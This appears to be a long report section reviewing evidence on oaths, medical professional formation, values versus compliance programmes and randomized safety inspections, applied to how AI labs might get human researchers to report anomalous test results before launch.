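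IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* notes that earlier studies of oaths had mixed results, and mentions the Dutch banker's oath as a prominent example from business. Since 2015, staff at Dutch banks have had to promise, among other things, to put customers' interests first, and a disciplinary tribunal can punish those who break the accompanying rules. The oath's effect is hard to evaluate because the country introduced the oath and the tribunal together, for all bank staff, so fear of the tribunal could explain any improvement in conduct since then just as well as the oath could.

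Canadian engineers have a much older ritual. Since 1925, graduates have taken an obligation at a private ceremony, with words by Rudyard Kipling, and received a ring to wear on the little finger of their working hand. The ritual is better designed than most oaths in one respect, because engineers feel the ring against the desk every day, long after the ceremony. The ring also marks them as members of a profession with duties that an employer can't cancel. Supporters of formation often admire the ritual for these reasons, but researchers have hardly measured its effect. Measuring it would be difficult because so many Canadian engineers wear the ring that there is no obvious comparison group. Many of them also need a licence, so a good safety record could be due to the licensing body.

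Several people have proposed an oath for AI developers, including the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who published a version of the doctors' Hippocratic oath for AI practitioners in 2018. Such oaths tend to be so general that people can easily believe they have kept them. A researcher who has sworn to develop AI for the benefit of humanity can launch on time in good conscience if they think the product will benefit humanity. It would be harder to justify a launch that broke the promise "I will tell the safety committee about any result I can't explain before I sign a launch report". Zickfeld and colleagues didn't test an oath like that, but a lab could use their method to do so. It could write ten versions, give each to a random group of staff before an exercise with a hidden fault, and see which group reports the fault most often.

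### What the successful programmes have in common

The programmes that changed conduct were mostly about something specific. Students learned about buying meat, players promised to be honest just before declaring income, and advisers studied what they owed to clients. This may also be why training on plagiarism did better than training on research integrity. People who have learned a general principle still have to notice when it applies, and Darley and Batson's experiment with hurried seminary students suggests that they can easily fail to.

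Lessons also seem to work better when they have support from outside the classroom. The advisers had a regulator and could lose their licences. Some of the students had a teacher who acted on the argument, or saw classmates take the pledge. Early-career scientists reported behaving better when a mentor cared about ethics, and worse when the mentor talked about how to survive in the field. This evidence doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if a lab offered the lesson without the support.

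Timing is harder to judge. The oaths worked when people took them moments before the choice, but developers who had just been thinking about the ACM code showed no benefit, so a fresh reminder isn't enough. The exam may have affected advisers for years, perhaps because they studied hard for it and then used what they learned every day. We picked out these features after seeing the results, so some may be coincidences.

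Nobody in the successful studies had to stand up to a boss. A student can choose not to eat chicken, and an adviser can decline to mislead a client, without asking anyone. Of the four kinds of conduct that matter most in a lab, this evidence bears mainly on those a person can carry out alone, such as reporting an anomaly. It gives some reason to think that a lab could teach its researchers to report an unusual score, especially if they practise on realistic cases with a senior colleague who does the same, but almost no reason to think that the same training would lead them to object when a manager decides to launch anyway.

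## What medicine shows about training and conduct

Doctors train for longer than almost anyone else. In the US, they spend four years in medical school and then usually three to six years in residency, doing supervised work in one specialty. Schools keep teachers' comments about students, licensing boards publish the names of doctors they discipline, and hospitals and pharmacies record how doctors treat patients. Researchers can therefore compare how doctors trained with what they did years later. Very few studies of ethics courses in other fields have made this comparison.

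### How students become doctors

Professional identity formation happens gradually, mostly on hospital wards. Students start by watching, then question patients, then make small decisions that a senior doctor checks, and eventually work alone. Patients and nurses begin to treat them as doctors, and they come to see themselves that way. In 1990 the medical educator George Miller described four levels at which a school can test students: whether they know what to do, know how to do it, can show it in an exam, and do it in practice. In 2016 Cruess, Cruess and Steinert added a fifth level, "is", for people who behave as doctors should because being a doctor has become part of who they are.

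People at that level should behave well when nobody is checking. But students pick up bad habits in the same way, through the hidden curriculum. A student who has just heard a lecture on respecting patients may watch a surgeon mock a patient, see the whole team laugh, and remember that the surgeon will grade the student. *Socialization to professionalism in medical schools* reports that students have used the word "cringe" to describe how they feel about professionalism teaching, and argues that schools need teachers who are exemplary role models.

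Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis (1994) surveyed students in their clinical years at six Pennsylvania medical schools. Of the 665 who replied, 58% said they had done something they believed was unethical, and 62% thought that at least some of their ethical principles had eroded. Erosion was more common among those who had behaved unethically to fit in with the team or for fear of a poor evaluation. But only about a third of the students replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

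Several studies suggest that empathy also falls during training. Hojat and colleagues (2009) repeatedly gave students at Jefferson Medical College the same questionnaire. Scores held steady for two years, fell in the third, when students start spending most of their time with patients, and had not recovered by graduation. Colliver and colleagues (2010) re-examined 11 such studies and called reports of a decline greatly exaggerated. The changes were very small, many students hadn't replied, and the questionnaires recorded how empathetic students thought they were. Scores may have fallen because students judged themselves more strictly after a year with seriously ill people.

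In a study that came closer to testing what students notice, Hébert and colleagues (1992) asked University of Toronto students in all four years to read short cases and list the ethical issues. Second-years listed more issues than first-years, but fourth-years listed fewer than first-years. Each year was a different group of students at one school, and the older ones may have left out issues they thought minor. Still, if the result is right, it is a warning for labs, because a researcher who no longer notices that an odd score raises a question won't consider whether to report it.

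### What student records predict

*Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 doctors whom US state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 doctors who had clean records. The disciplined doctors had graduated from three US medical schools, and the others had graduated from the same schools at about the same time. Researchers who didn't know which doctors had been disciplined searched their student files for criticism of professional behaviour, such as unreliable attendance at clinic. They found enough criticism to classify 92 of the disciplined doctors (39.1%) and 90 of the others (19.2%) as having behaved unprofessionally in medical school.

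The study reports this difference as an odds ratio. The odds of having a bad record are the number of doctors with one divided by the number without, which is 92/143, or about 0.64, for the disciplined doctors and 90/379, or about 0.24, for the others. The ratio of the two is about 2.7. After adjusting for grades, admission test scores, sex and specialty, the researchers estimated the odds ratio at 3.0 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). Because discipline is rare, an odds ratio of 3.0 means that students with a bad record were roughly three times as likely as other students to be disciplined later.

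They also calculated the population attributable risk, the share of all disciplinary cases that would disappear if the extra risk linked to unprofessional behaviour disappeared. It depends on how common the behaviour is among disciplined doctors (P) and how much it multiplies the risk (RR):

P × (RR − 1) / RR = 0.391 × (3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 26%

The equivalent figures were 7% for failing courses in the first two years and 1% for low admission test scores. But calling later trouble "attributable" to the behaviour assumes that the behaviour, or something that would disappear with it, is the cause. Drug or alcohol use was the most common violation, at 15% of the total. Teaching punctuality to a student who misses clinic because of a drinking problem won't protect their future patients.

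The study is better evidence for selection than for formation. The doctors it compared had attended the same schools, so it can't show how those schools affected them. It does show that some differences between students lasted through years of training. But these doctors graduated between 1970 and 1999, so many probably had little formal teaching in professionalism. LeBlanc (2007), in *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records*, notes that most medical curricula didn't mention the subject until a few decades ago.

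It would also be a mistake for medical schools to expel every student with a bad record. Suppose boards eventually discipline 2% of graduates. Of 10,000 graduates, 200 will be disciplined, and about 78 of those will have had a bad record as students. About 1,880 of the 9,800 who are never disciplined will also have had one. A school that expelled everyone with a bad record would lose about 24 sound doctors for each one who would later have been disciplined, and would still miss most of the doctors who were disciplined.

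*What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* suggests a milder approach, in which boards ask applicants about disciplinary action at medical school and monitor those who had any more closely. A lab could do something similar with new researchers. In the Papadakis study, the strongest warning sign was repeated irresponsibility, such as failing to follow up on tasks in patient care. It appeared in the files of 20 disciplined doctors and only four of the others. With so few people, the odds ratio, estimated at 8.5, could be anywhere from 1.8 to 40.1. A manager who sees a new tester repeatedly leave small anomalies unexplained has a reason to supervise them for longer.

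### What stays with doctors when they move

If formation lasts, doctors from different residencies should still practise differently years later. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) describes a test of this in obstetrics. Asch and colleagues studied 4.9 million births attended by 4,124 obstetricians in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The obstetricians had trained in 107 residency programmes, which the researchers ranked by how often mothers in their graduates' care had major complications, such as infection or haemorrhage. After they adjusted for differences between patients, the rate was 10.3% for graduates of the best fifth of programmes and 13.6% for graduates of the worst fifth.

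The best programmes may simply attract the best students. To check, the researchers adjusted for scores on licensing exams, which most doctors take near the start of residency, and the rankings hardly changed. But they had complete scores for only 74% of the doctors, and the exams may not measure carefulness or manual skill.

Graduates of the best programmes may also get jobs at better hospitals. Kissel and Roy (2025), in *The Role of Physician Training in Racial Disparities in Maternal Healthcare*, dealt with this by comparing obstetricians who worked at the same hospital in the same month. Women who go into labour unexpectedly usually get whoever is on shift, so their doctor is largely a matter of chance. Among the middle half of 272 residencies, graduates' complication rates differed by only about one percentage point, and Kissel and Roy call the effect of residency small.

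That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier gap of 3.3 points, because it measures the spread of the middle half of residencies rather than the average gap between the top and bottom fifths. If residencies follow a bell curve, that gap is about twice the spread, so the newer estimate is equivalent to a gap of about two points, some of which is chance. Training may well have a lasting effect on skill, but part of the apparent training effect in the earlier study probably came from the hospital. Kissel and Roy also couldn't separate the effect of what residencies teach from the effect of whom they attract.

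Studies of doctors who move suggest that the workplace matters even more. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, followed US cardiologists treating heart attacks between 1998 and 2012. Some regions favoured an early invasive procedure, while others tried drugs first. Of 19,945 cardiologists, 3,089 moved to a new region. Within a year they had gone 60% to 80% of the way towards local practice, and then they stopped changing. A cardiologist who moved from a region where 40% of patients had the procedure to one where 60% did would typically raise their rate by 12 to 16 percentage points. Doctors who moved late in their careers adapted about as much as those who moved early.

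In *Fitting in?*, Chen, Richards and Shriver studied obstetricians who had little choice about moving because their hospitals in Florida had closed their maternity units. This matters because doctors who choose to move may want to change how they work. The obstetricians all moved to hospitals less than 20 miles away, where colleagues intervened less in births. The share of births they handled without any procedure quickly rose by 11 percentage points, or a third, and stayed up, though their mix of patients hadn't changed.

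Competent doctors disagree about when to intervene, so none of these doctors became less honest by adopting their colleagues' methods. The studies don't prove that an honest person becomes dishonest after a year among dishonest colleagues. But many decisions in an AI lab are also matters of judgment, such as how large a change in a score deserves a rerun. A careful tester hired from a more cautious company could, within a year, be rerunning few more tests than anyone else. The same evidence is encouraging for a lab that wants to improve, because even experienced people can change quickly when those around them work differently.

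### A rule that forms

Drug companies used to give medical students meals, pens and other gifts, and some schools began restricting these gifts in the early 2000s. In *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, King, Essick and colleagues asked whether the restrictions affected what students later prescribed as doctors. They identified 14 US schools that had a policy by 2004 and looked at prescriptions from July 2008 to March 2009. For each of three new psychiatric drugs, they measured how often doctors chose it over older drugs of the same type. None was a breakthrough, so a high rate may partly reflect marketing.

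Younger doctors might prescribe differently from older ones whatever their school's policy, so the researchers also compared older and younger graduates of 20 schools that adopted a policy only in 2008, after both groups had graduated. The table gives the share of prescriptions that went to each of the two new drugs with a clear result.

| Drug and schools | Earlier graduates | Later graduates |
|---|---|---|
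| Stimulant, schools with early gift rules | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Stimulant, comparison schools | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Antipsychotic, schools with early gift rules | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Antipsychotic, comparison schools | 1.2% | 1.4% |

For the stimulant, the share was 1.5 points lower among later graduates of the schools with early rules and 0.8 points higher at the comparison schools, so the difference-in-differences estimate is that the rules lowered the share by 2.3 points. After adjusting for specialty, how patients paid and other factors, King and colleagues estimated odds ratios of 0.44 for the stimulant and 0.25 for the antipsychotic. For the third drug, an antidepressant, the odds ratio was 1.54 and not statistically significant.

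These results are less solid than they look from the odds ratios. The raw shares for the stimulant give an odds ratio of about 0.7, so much of the estimated effect depends on the adjustments. Only 102 doctors in the study prescribed the antipsychotic. But many of the schools with early rules adopted them to comply with state laws or military regulations, so there is less reason than usual to worry that these schools were simply more ethical.

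The study is unusual because the schools could no longer check or punish these doctors. If the rules did change what graduates prescribed four or five years later, they must have changed something in the graduates, perhaps their trust in sales representatives or their sense of what a doctor should accept from them. King and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the rules from that of any teaching that came with them. Some graduates may also have gone on to residencies with similar rules.

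American Medical News (2013) reports that the share of US medical schools with a gift ban rose from 13% in 2008 to 53% in 2011–12. Rules also seem to affect doctors who are still subject to them. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* reports that Eisenberg and colleagues (2020) found opioid prescribing was 8.8% lower where academic medical centres had four kinds of restriction on drug companies in place. That could be because doctors obeyed the rules rather than because the rules formed them.

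A rule that exists only in a handbook is unlikely to shape people's views or conduct. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes interviews with clinical scientists at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, in which fewer than half could describe their institution's conflict-of-interest policy. A gift ban is easier to notice, because students see that nobody brings free lunches even if they have never read the policy. An AI lab could try the same approach with bonuses. If it never paid its testers for meeting a launch date, people who started their careers there might come to regard such payments as improper and take that view to their next employer.

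### The duty to report a colleague

Doctors' duty to report colleagues who are unfit to practise resembles what a lab would ask of its researchers, because reporting can harm the person who speaks up and embarrass the organisation. Eric Campbell and colleagues (2007) surveyed US doctors about this duty in 2003 and 2004. According to a summary by the Commonwealth Fund, 96% agreed that doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45% of those who knew of one had failed to report at least once. Similarly, 93% said doctors should report all medical errors, but 46% of those who knew of an error had failed to report one.

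People are unlikely to exaggerate their own failures, so the true gap may be wider. KFF Health News' *Physicians Often Do Not Follow Professional Standards, Study Finds* reports 1,662 replies to 3,504 questionnaires, and doctors who had neglected their duties may also have been less inclined to answer.

*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, by DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, describes a second survey, which 1,891 of 2,938 eligible doctors answered in 2009. Of these, 64% "completely" agreed with the duty to report. This doesn't mean support had collapsed since the first survey, because the researchers had revised questions that almost everyone agreed with, and the 64% excludes doctors who agreed only somewhat. Seventeen per cent had known of an unfit colleague in the previous three years, and 67% of those doctors had reported the most recent case.

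Among doctors who knew of an unfit colleague, the most common reason for having stayed silent at some point was a belief that someone else was dealing with it (19%). Others thought nothing would happen if they spoke up (15%) or feared retribution (12%). Better character might help people overcome the fear of retribution, but a lab can much more easily address the belief that someone else is dealing with a problem, by making one named person responsible for each anomaly and letting everyone see whether that person has acted.

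Where doctors worked made a large difference:

| Workplace | Reported the unfit colleague |
|---|---|
| University or medical school | 77% |
| Hospital or clinic | 76% |
| Group practice | 71% |
| Practice with one or two doctors | 44% |

These figures are adjusted for sex, specialty, experience and whether doctors trained in the US. Since all these doctors had been through a long formation, the workplace may explain the difference. A hospital has officials whose job is to receive such reports, whereas in a two-person practice the unfit doctor may be the reporter's business partner. The evidence is limited, though, because doctors choose where to work and only 63 of those in the smallest practices knew of a case.

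Training may matter too. Graduates of US medical schools reported a colleague in 73% of cases, and graduates of foreign schools in 45%. Supporters of formation could say that US schools instil the duty to report better. It is just as plausible that doctors trained abroad feel less secure in their jobs and have more to lose by accusing a colleague.

An editorial on the survey calls for more education, better socialisation into professional norms and more protection for whistleblowers (quoted in Newswise, 2010). The survey can't show which would help most, but it does show that about a third of doctors stayed silent about the latest case they knew of, despite years of training. In Campbell's earlier survey, almost everyone agreed with the duty, but many failed to act on it. An AI lab that relies on a short course and a statement of values shouldn't expect better results.

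### The same checklist in different hospitals

Hospitals have also tried the same rules in very different conditions. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, the team confirms the patient's identity, counts the sponges and introduce themselves by name. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied the checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to New Delhi, comparing nearly 4,000 patients from before its introduction with nearly 4,000 from after.

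Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and the hospitals reported using it almost every time. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist.

| | Before the checklist | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, WHO pilot | 1.5% | 0.8% |
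| Complications, WHO pilot | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape suggested in an editorial that many surgical teams there hadn't really been using the checklist. A nurse can tick "team introductions" when no one has spoken. The pilot hospitals had local leaders who introduced the checklist and trained people to use it. In a follow-up, complications fell most at the hospitals where staff's opinions of teamwork and safety improved most, though with eight hospitals this is only suggestive.

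The difference may have other explanations. The pilot had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed. Ontario's hospitals also started with far fewer deaths and had less room to improve, and their results don't rule out a fall in deaths of as much as a fifth. But the checklist can evidently help when people use it. In a trial at two Norwegian hospitals, which introduced it to surgical specialties in random order, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% (Haugen and colleagues, 2015).

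South Carolina made the surgical checklist voluntary and offered hospitals lengthy support in using it. In the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while in the other 44 they rose from 3.50% to 3.71% (Haynes and colleagues, 2017). Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better run than those that don't, so we can't conclude that the support caused the improvement. The results do suggest that a checklist can coincide with real improvement across many hospitals when those hospitals want to use it.

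Under a programme that began in 2004, doctors in Michigan's intensive-care units followed five steps when inserting a catheter into a large vein, including washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported that, across 103 units, infections fell from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. Many people credited the fall to a simple checklist.

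Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2011), including Pronovost, later offered a fuller explanation. The programme had persuaded staff that these infections were preventable failures, when many had thought them unavoidable in intensive care. Units saw their own infection rates and knew that others were doing better. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and hospital executives backed them. On this account, the rule worked because the programme also changed norms and gave junior staff power. But the researchers developed this explanation after the programme had succeeded, when it is easy to find reasons for success.

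England's attempt to repeat it, called Matching Michigan, had a better design. More than 200 intensive-care units joined in groups at different times, so researchers could see whether infections fell faster once a group had started. Bion and colleagues (2013) found that the rate in adult units dropped from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days, but the decline didn't speed up after the training. Infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care were also falling. Something else, perhaps earlier national campaigns against hospital infections, probably caused much of the improvement.

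Researchers who observed English units found that many staff saw the programme as one more government demand, whereas doctors and nurses in Michigan had felt that the programme there was their own. Supporters of formation and organisational change can reasonably say that England copied the programme's steps but didn't gain the same commitment from staff. Sceptics can reply that English units had already made most of the available gains. They can add that Michigan's units had no comparison group, and that a design like England's might have made the original programme look less impressive too.

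The effect of a lab's pre-launch checklist depends on what happens when someone skips an item. Take the item "rerun any test whose score has changed sharply". If the most junior tester can stop the launch until somebody has done it, the item gives that tester power over the launch. But if a manager can tick the box on everyone's behalf without anyone rerunning the test, the lab will report excellent compliance while its risk stays the same.

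### What an AI lab can borrow

Medicine has several advantages that AI labs lack, and the most obvious is the licence. A US doctor can't practise without one, and a state board can take it away. *Empirical findings of fitness-for-duty evaluations* reports 7,942 disciplinary actions against US doctors in 2015, of which more than 1,200 restricted a licence. AI researchers need no licence, so if one lab dismisses someone for hiding a result, another can hire them the next week without knowing why they left. The licence also protects good conduct, because a doctor can tell an employer that obeying an order would end their career, while a researcher who refuses to sign off a launch can cite only their own judgement.

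Doctors also usually have a patient in front of them. An obstetrician who makes a mistake may see the haemorrhage within minutes, which teaches a lesson and makes it hard to forget whom the rules protect. An AI researcher who accepts an odd test score without rerunning the test will probably see no consequences. If the model does harm people, it may do so months later, in another country, and in a way that nobody can trace back to the skipped rerun. Exercises with planted faults can partly make up for this, because testers quickly learn what they missed.

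Supervised practice would be easier to copy. A resident sees thousands of patients while a senior doctor checks their decisions, whereas a new researcher may run important tests within weeks. A lab could require new testers to work alongside an experienced one for their first 20 launches, explain each decision to rerun or ignore a result, and take sole responsibility only after that. It would have to choose the experienced testers carefully, because the trainees will learn their shortcuts too. Twenty launches can't provide as much experience as a residency, and while human anatomy stays the same, a test that worked on last year's models may be useless on this year's.

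The differences matter less for some findings than for others. Cardiologists adapted to new colleagues without a regulator requiring it, and there is no obvious reason why AI researchers would be less influenced by theirs. But the gift rules applied to students about to enter a profession with a strong idea of its duty to patients. AI researchers have no such shared idea. Someone who learns at one lab to refuse launch bonuses may also join another where everybody takes them, and if they adapt as readily as the cardiologists did, they may lose the habit within a year.

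## Values programmes and compliance programmes compared

Like other large companies, an AI lab can't count on a profession to form its staff. Most large US companies now have an ethics and compliance programme. Some programmes focus mainly on the company's values, and others mainly on the penalties for misconduct. Researchers have compared the two approaches, but usually by asking employees.

### Paine's two strategies

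Lynn Sharp Paine, a business ethicist at Harvard, distinguished compliance strategies from integrity strategies in *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994). A compliance strategy aims to prevent crime. Lawyers usually run it, and they assume employees follow their self-interest, so they limit employees' discretion, audit them and punish violations. An integrity strategy aims to have employees govern themselves by standards the company has chosen. Managers run it, and they assume people also care about values, ideals and what their colleagues think.

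In one of Paine's examples, customers and officials in more than 40 states accused the retailer Sears in 1992 of selling unnecessary repairs at its car-repair centres. Sears had set mechanics minimum work quotas and paid the staff who dealt with customers a commission on sales. A stricter rule against fraud would have left these incentives in place, whereas a manager following an integrity strategy would have asked how they were affecting the staff.

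Paine's integrity strategy keeps audits and penalties, and it also changes what the company rewards. So even if it works better than a compliance strategy, that doesn't show that a company can do without enforcement or that forming people is enough.

American lawyers moved in the opposite direction (Regan, 2006, *Risky Business*). In 1908 the American Bar Association told lawyers to obey their own consciences rather than their clients'. In 1983 it adopted model rules that omitted such aspirations and included only what a state bar could enforce, partly because fewer people believed that lawyers shared the same ideals. A lab that hires physicists, programmers and salespeople from a dozen countries has a similar difficulty. But Regan warns that rules against misconduct may not make anyone want to behave well.

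### What employees of six companies said

Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, asked more than 10,000 randomly selected employees at six large US companies what they thought their company's ethics programme was for. They then compared the answers with seven signs that a programme was working: less misconduct, more awareness of ethical issues, better decisions, stronger commitment to the company, and more willingness to seek advice, give managers bad news and report violations. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi (2017) summarise the results in *Regulating for ethical culture*.

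| What employees thought the programme was for | Results |
|---|---|
| Encouraging shared values | Best on all seven outcomes |
| Preventing, detecting and punishing violations | Helpful, but less so |
| Keeping good relations with customers and other outsiders | Helpful, but less so |
| Protecting top managers from blame | Harmful, with more misconduct and less awareness of ethical issues |

Most programmes combine values and compliance. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi think that a programme mainly about values can be highly effective if the company also disciplines people who break the rules.

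How a company behaved seemed to matter more than the type of programme. The researchers looked at nine features of company culture, including leaders' commitment to ethics, fair treatment of staff and open discussion of ethical problems. *Modeling the Message* (Killingsworth, 2012) reports that all nine were associated with better results on all seven outcomes. *The Business Ethics Program* (International Trade Administration) notes that familiarity with the code of conduct was relatively unimportant.

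Willingness to give managers bad news was among the things most strongly linked to perceived fairness. If fairness causes that willingness, a lab that wants staff to report odd test scores might gain more from fair treatment of the last person who raised a false alarm than from a new statement of values.

Weaver and Treviño's *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* (1999) surveyed staff at one large financial company. Employees gave better answers on seven outcomes if they thought the company's ethics programme was about values, and on four if they thought it was about compliance. The combination of the two was linked to willingness to report misconduct, which is some evidence that neither approach makes the other redundant.

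### Why surveys can flatter values programmes

In these surveys, the same employees described both the programme and its results. Suppose two researchers at a lab have been through the same programme. One has just been promoted and rates everything about the lab highly, including the programme and the staff's honesty. The other has just lost a project and rates everything poorly. Across thousands of such employees, high opinions of the programme will correlate with reports of good conduct, even if the programme has changed nobody's conduct.

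Some of the questions also overlap in a way that favours values programmes. To measure commitment, the researchers asked whether employees agreed that "I feel attached to the company because of its values." Someone who thinks the ethics programme is about values will probably agree more readily than someone who thinks it is about catching wrongdoers, regardless of how either behaves at work.

The question about misconduct is better because it covers what employees have seen others do, which people report more honestly than their own conduct. But the misconduct could shape employees' view of the ethics programme, rather than the other way round. An employee who has watched managers hide a fraud has good reason to conclude that the programme exists to protect those managers.

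Experiments can avoid these problems, but a well-known one that Killingsworth uses to support values messages failed to replicate. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) gave students a maths test they could cheat on without getting caught. Students who had first listed books they read at school claimed about four right answers on average. Those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed about three, much the same as students who couldn't cheat. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) combined results from 19 laboratories that repeated the experiment and found that recalling the Commandments didn't reduce cheating.

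### Fear of sanctions and belief in the rules

The psychologists Tom Tyler and Steven Blader studied why individual employees follow rules. One possible reason is fear of getting caught. Another is that employees think the company has the right to make the rules, which Tyler and Blader call legitimacy, or that its values match their own.

Blader and Tyler describe two studies in an article for NYU Stern. In the first, 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank said how often they followed rules, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they broke them. Legitimacy and shared values predicted their answers better than the expected likelihood and consequences of getting caught.

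The second study covered 4,430 employees across the US and 831 supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *Employee Rule Adherence*. This time, employees who expected their managers to notice what they did followed rules more on all three measures. Detection and its consequences mattered more than legitimacy and shared values for ordinary compliance, but less for following rules unobserved and for not breaking them. Because people may misreport their own conduct, Blader and Tyler also had supervisors rate some of the employees. They concluded from the two studies that legitimacy and shared values generally have the stronger influence.

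The two studies may differ because surveys can miss the effect of monitoring when everyone is monitored in much the same way, as people in one division of a bank are. Even if monitoring makes all of them follow the rules more, it can't explain why some follow them more than others, so it will look unimportant. The employees in the second study worked for many companies, whose monitoring presumably varied more, and that study did find that monitoring had an influence.

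The same caution applies to an earlier estimate cited in Tyler (2005), *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, that incentives at work explain about 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour. The estimate describes differences between employees under existing incentives, so it doesn't show how many would break the rules if their employers stopped checking. Killingsworth's claim that inner motives drove over 80% of "compliance choices" is too strong, because the surveys didn't follow individual choices.

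The Institute for Public Relations concludes that managers should reduce or eliminate monitoring. The second study is a poor basis for that advice, since employees who expected to be caught followed the rules more. Tyler accepts that surveillance can work if a company spends enough on it, but objects that it is expensive and shows employees that the company doesn't trust them. He advises companies to use fair procedures, which he considers the main source of legitimacy. For example, a lab could let researchers challenge a test threshold before punishing anyone for ignoring it.

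A more awkward problem with applying this research to AI labs is that Tyler and Blader studied obedience, whereas a lab also needs people who will refuse to skip a test and object to a superior. One statement they used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified." A researcher who firmly believes this will probably follow the testing rules on an ordinary day, but the same belief is a reason to go along if a manager suggests launching without rerunning a test.

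### What random inspections did

None of these researchers assigned programmes to companies at random, so they couldn't rule out other differences between the companies as the cause of their results. The strongest evidence for enforcement comes from workplace safety, because regulators there have sometimes chosen which workplaces to inspect by lottery.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not picked. The researchers looked at how each group changed over time, according to a US Department of Labor review, so lasting differences between the workplaces can't easily explain the results. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers'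 compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal programme. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the study covered 13,251 of them from 2001 to 2010. Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that serious injuries were 3% lower over four years at the workplaces the lottery selected. OSHA inspected only about 80% of those, so the estimated effect of an inspection was a reduction of roughly 4% (3 ÷ 0.8), or 0.8 fewer serious injuries. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if the estimate is right, OSHA spent about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented.

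This result is less certain than the Californian one. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. The estimate may be too low, because OSHA inspected 24% of the unselected workplaces within the next three years. But OSHA targeted workplaces with high injury rates, which gives employers a reason to record fewer injuries. Together, the two studies make it likely that inspections prevent some injuries, but the larger one suggests that the effect is small.

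These studies are better evidence of cause and effect than the employee surveys, but they compare inspections with no inspections, and none tested a values programme. Besides threatening people, inspectors may point out hazards the employer hadn't noticed, such as a missing guard on a saw. An inspector at an AI lab would find few hazards as easy to see or as cheap to fix.

### Safety climate and accidents

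If a values programme improves a company's culture, and culture prevents accidents, then workplaces with a better safety climate should have fewer accidents. They do, but the relationship is fairly weak. In a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Christian and colleagues (2009) found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries, and −0.14 when climate was measured by individual workers' own views. Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that a better climate always went with fewer accidents.

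If safety climate had nothing to do with accidents, about 50 of every 100 teams with a better-than-average climate would have fewer accidents than the typical team. With a correlation of −0.39, about 63 would, and with −0.14, about 54 (assuming both measures follow bell curves). A lab could reasonably use a climate survey to decide which teams to look at first, but it would be unwise to assume a team with a good score is safe.

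Accidents also change the safety climate. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably think less of their managers' commitment to safety. Beus and colleagues (2010) separated studies by whether climate or injuries came first, and found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries. However, Clarke (2006) found the most consistent relationship in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards. Climate therefore does seem to predict future accidents to some extent, but a survey taken after an accident can make climate look more important than it is.

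Even if climate predicts accidents, that doesn't show that it prevents them, because a wealthy company may have both safer machines and happier staff. A good climate also doesn't have to come from a values programme. Beus and colleagues found that the most reliable predictor of injuries was how committed workers thought managers were to safety, and workers may judge that by whether managers enforce the rules. Killingsworth cites a KPMG survey in which employees at companies with comprehensive compliance programmes thought much better of their leaders' ethics than employees elsewhere.

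### Using both

Audits could make researchers at a lab with a good values programme feel distrusted and report less, but the lab might still learn of more problems overall. Suppose there are 100 odd scores in a year and researchers report 80 of them without an audit. An audit that catches half of the rest would bring the total to 90. If researchers resented the audit and reported only 70, the audit would catch 15 of the other 30, for a total of 85. The lab would learn of fewer odd scores than it would without an audit only if researchers reported fewer than 60.

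A weak audit is much riskier. If it caught only one in ten of the unreported scores, the lab would know less than before if voluntary reports fell from 80 to 77. Crowding out, in which a penalty weakens people's sense of duty, is a good argument against token enforcement but a much weaker one against audits that find most of what people hide.

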